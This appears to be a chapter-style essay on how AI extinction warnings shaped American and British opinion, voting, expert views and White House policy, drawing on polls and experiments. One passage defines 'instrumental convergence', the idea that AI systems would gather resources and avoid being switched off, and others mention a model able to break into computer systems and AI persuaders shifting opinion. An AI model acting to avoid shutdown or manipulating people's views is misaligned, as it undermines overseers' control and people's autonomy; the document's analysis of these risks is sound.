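The largest measured change in American opinion came in 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives six years of responses on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

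The rise followed both the release of ChatGPT and the two warnings of that spring, so the timing of Pew's surveys doesn't let us separate their effects. The effects of the book and the call for a prohibition are easier to test, because both came between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026. Concern rose from 50 to 52 percent over that year, which could easily be chance. However, someone who was already worried about losing a job to AI would give Pew the same answer after starting to worry about extinction too.

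Answers to a question about extinction itself give no clearer sign that the warnings worked. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In November, six months after the one-sentence statement, the figure was 43 percent (YouGov, 2023). It had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. The later samples were much smaller, so changes of three or four points mean little.

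By 2026 people's answers depended much more on their politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals after 2023, while it stayed at about 45 percent among conservatives. The warnings may have persuaded only one side, but liberals may also have been reacting to Trump's enthusiasm for AI. Either way, the division would make it harder to get a treaty through the Senate.

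People in Britain became more likely to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In 2016, only 5 percent chose robots or AI when they could name up to three likely causes, and YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in the year of ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement. Even so, in a later YouGov survey of several Western countries, only 9 to 16 percent chose AI, compared with 53 to 65 percent who chose nuclear war. Another YouGov survey found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Many people evidently worry about AI without considering it one of the most likely causes of extinction.

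Some officials also changed their views early. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds that support for regulating AI among Republican officials grew from a minority to a majority. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may also explain the shift, and local officials do not negotiate treaties.

### Believing it and voting on it

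*The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Of all those surveyed, 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

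That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everybody else, about one in eighteen did. Rounding makes these fractions uncertain, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have had little effect on whether people treated it as a political issue. Sylvia Eberhart's interviewers found a similar attitude toward the atomic bomb in 1946. Jain thinks opinion could change quickly once people feel AI's effects in their own lives, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

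Voters did react to data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about them helped Democrats win control of Congress in November, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development got little for their money. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building a data centre in their community. More than half called the subject a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more to them.

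The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical. It notes that 21 of the successful ballot measures against data centres were in Ohio, and that some measures only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its caution is reasonable, because someone who votes against a nearby data centre over noise may have no opinion about superintelligence.

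### How many people want to slow down?

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks around Amodei's essay. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Public First survey for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

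| Pollster and date in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Public First, 13–15 September | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Would slowing AI down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
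| AP-NORC, October | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

These large margins in favour of caution may not be new. In 2023, between 58 and 61 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on which arguments YouGov gave them first. A poll released with the October 2025 statement found that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proved safe.

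CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These answers are hard to reconcile unless China slows down too, but none of the questions in the table is about a halt that would bind China. In the 1950s, support for ending nuclear tests fell by half when Americans had only a Soviet promise to rely on. Support for a verified treaty on AI might therefore be higher than the table suggests, and support for the United States slowing down alone might be lower.

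### Experiments on the message

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how extinction warnings affect people's concerns about AI in three experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about the harm it does now, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms. But people still worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

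Hoes and Gilardi questioned people right after they had read the headlines, and Paul Ingram did the same with his nuclear winter graphics, so their experiments can't show how long the effect lasted. Research on other subjects suggests that it might fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how much a conversation changed people's opinions, then measured again months later. Human persuaders had moved opinion by 7.3 percentage points, but only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. AI persuaders' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Reading a few headlines would probably have even less lasting influence than a conversation. A campaign can repeat its message for years, though, which these experiments didn't test.

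Experts may be harder to persuade, because many have already heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each one of four passages to read. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Fewer than 30 people read each passage, so only a large difference between the passages' effects could have been distinguished from chance.

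In the survey, 78 percent of experts also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the fewest such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made the others worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

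Agreement with a warning can also depend on the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement in July 2023, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The paper's own survey compared attendees' views before and after a discussion at Harvard. Because the attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, the survey can't show how a talk would affect the wider public.

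### Warnings from people who sell the product

James Franck and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, but neither owned it nor could profit from selling it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, played down the danger of fallout. By contrast, the leaders of AI companies say their own product could cause extinction while asking investors for money to improve it.

Critics suspect that companies warn of extinction for commercial reasons. Such warnings can make AI sound powerful and therefore valuable, and safety rules could burden smaller competitors more than large ones. In an October 2023 interview cited by *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, accused big technology companies of lying about the danger of extinction.

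*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction produced the boom in investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people worry about faster development. The charge that people exaggerate the danger for their own gain doesn't fit everyone who has warned of it, either. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger before his shares had vested, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. It is hard to see how he gained from exaggerating. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

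The companies' requests are better evidence of their motives than how frightened they sound. A company's leaders can honestly fear AI and still prefer rules that suit them. Some of the requests would clearly help the companies. Willison notes that shortly before the July letter, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the output of another developer's model. An international limit on the pace of research would less obviously give the signatories an advantage, since it would restrain them as well.

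Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a common defence, that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone. This could explain why someone would sincerely warn about AI and keep building it. The defence is also convenient for the companies, because each can keep earning money until all the others agree to stop.

The public seems to have accepted the warning without trusting the companies that gave it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73 percent worried that the companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. The companies' warning may have strengthened the case for government regulation partly because people don't believe the companies will regulate themselves. But neither the polls nor the experiments varied who delivered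 the warning, so we can't tell whether a professor would have persuaded more people than a chief executive.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Some researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, lost jobs and pollution. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this doesn't happen with ordinary readers, who became more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about present harms. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

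Institutions may behave differently, because a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Comparing how hearings, grants and laws changed after each major warning could test that argument.

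### Why the warnings did not persuade the White House

Trump rejected the calls to slow down, arguing that doing so would give China an advantage. By 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, Trump had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence that month, Trump dismissed the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. He later signed the voluntary accord with AI companies and opened talks with Beijing, but he did not agree to slow development.

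The warnings gave Trump little reason to worry less about China. The July letter's signatories admit that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress (Fortune, 2026), so they could not offer him a way to check whether Chinese laboratories had slowed down too. By contrast, Eisenhower stopped nuclear tests in 1958 after Hans Bethe's panel had told him that monitoring could verify a halt.

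His administration did restrict AI when officials saw a more familiar danger. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials because it could break into computer systems. The government then barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had to suspend them entirely for several weeks. Fortune reports that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. These measures were costly and binding, but they were meant to keep a dangerous capability out of foreign hands, as most Americans wanted to do with the atomic bomb in 1945. They did not stop the companies from building stronger models.

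Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then persuade other countries to do the same. He argues that the technology is in no country's interest, even the builder's, because it could overpower every government. If Trump believed this, he would have no reason to race, whatever China did. But he has said that whoever wins AI wins, so the warnings have evidently not convinced him that the winner would be in danger too.

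Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published eleven days after Amodei's essay. He reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned about the threat of extinction and called for binding limits. Their support may help put a prohibition on the agenda, as countries without nuclear weapons did with the 2017 treaty banning them, but most companies racing to build superintelligence are in the United States and China.
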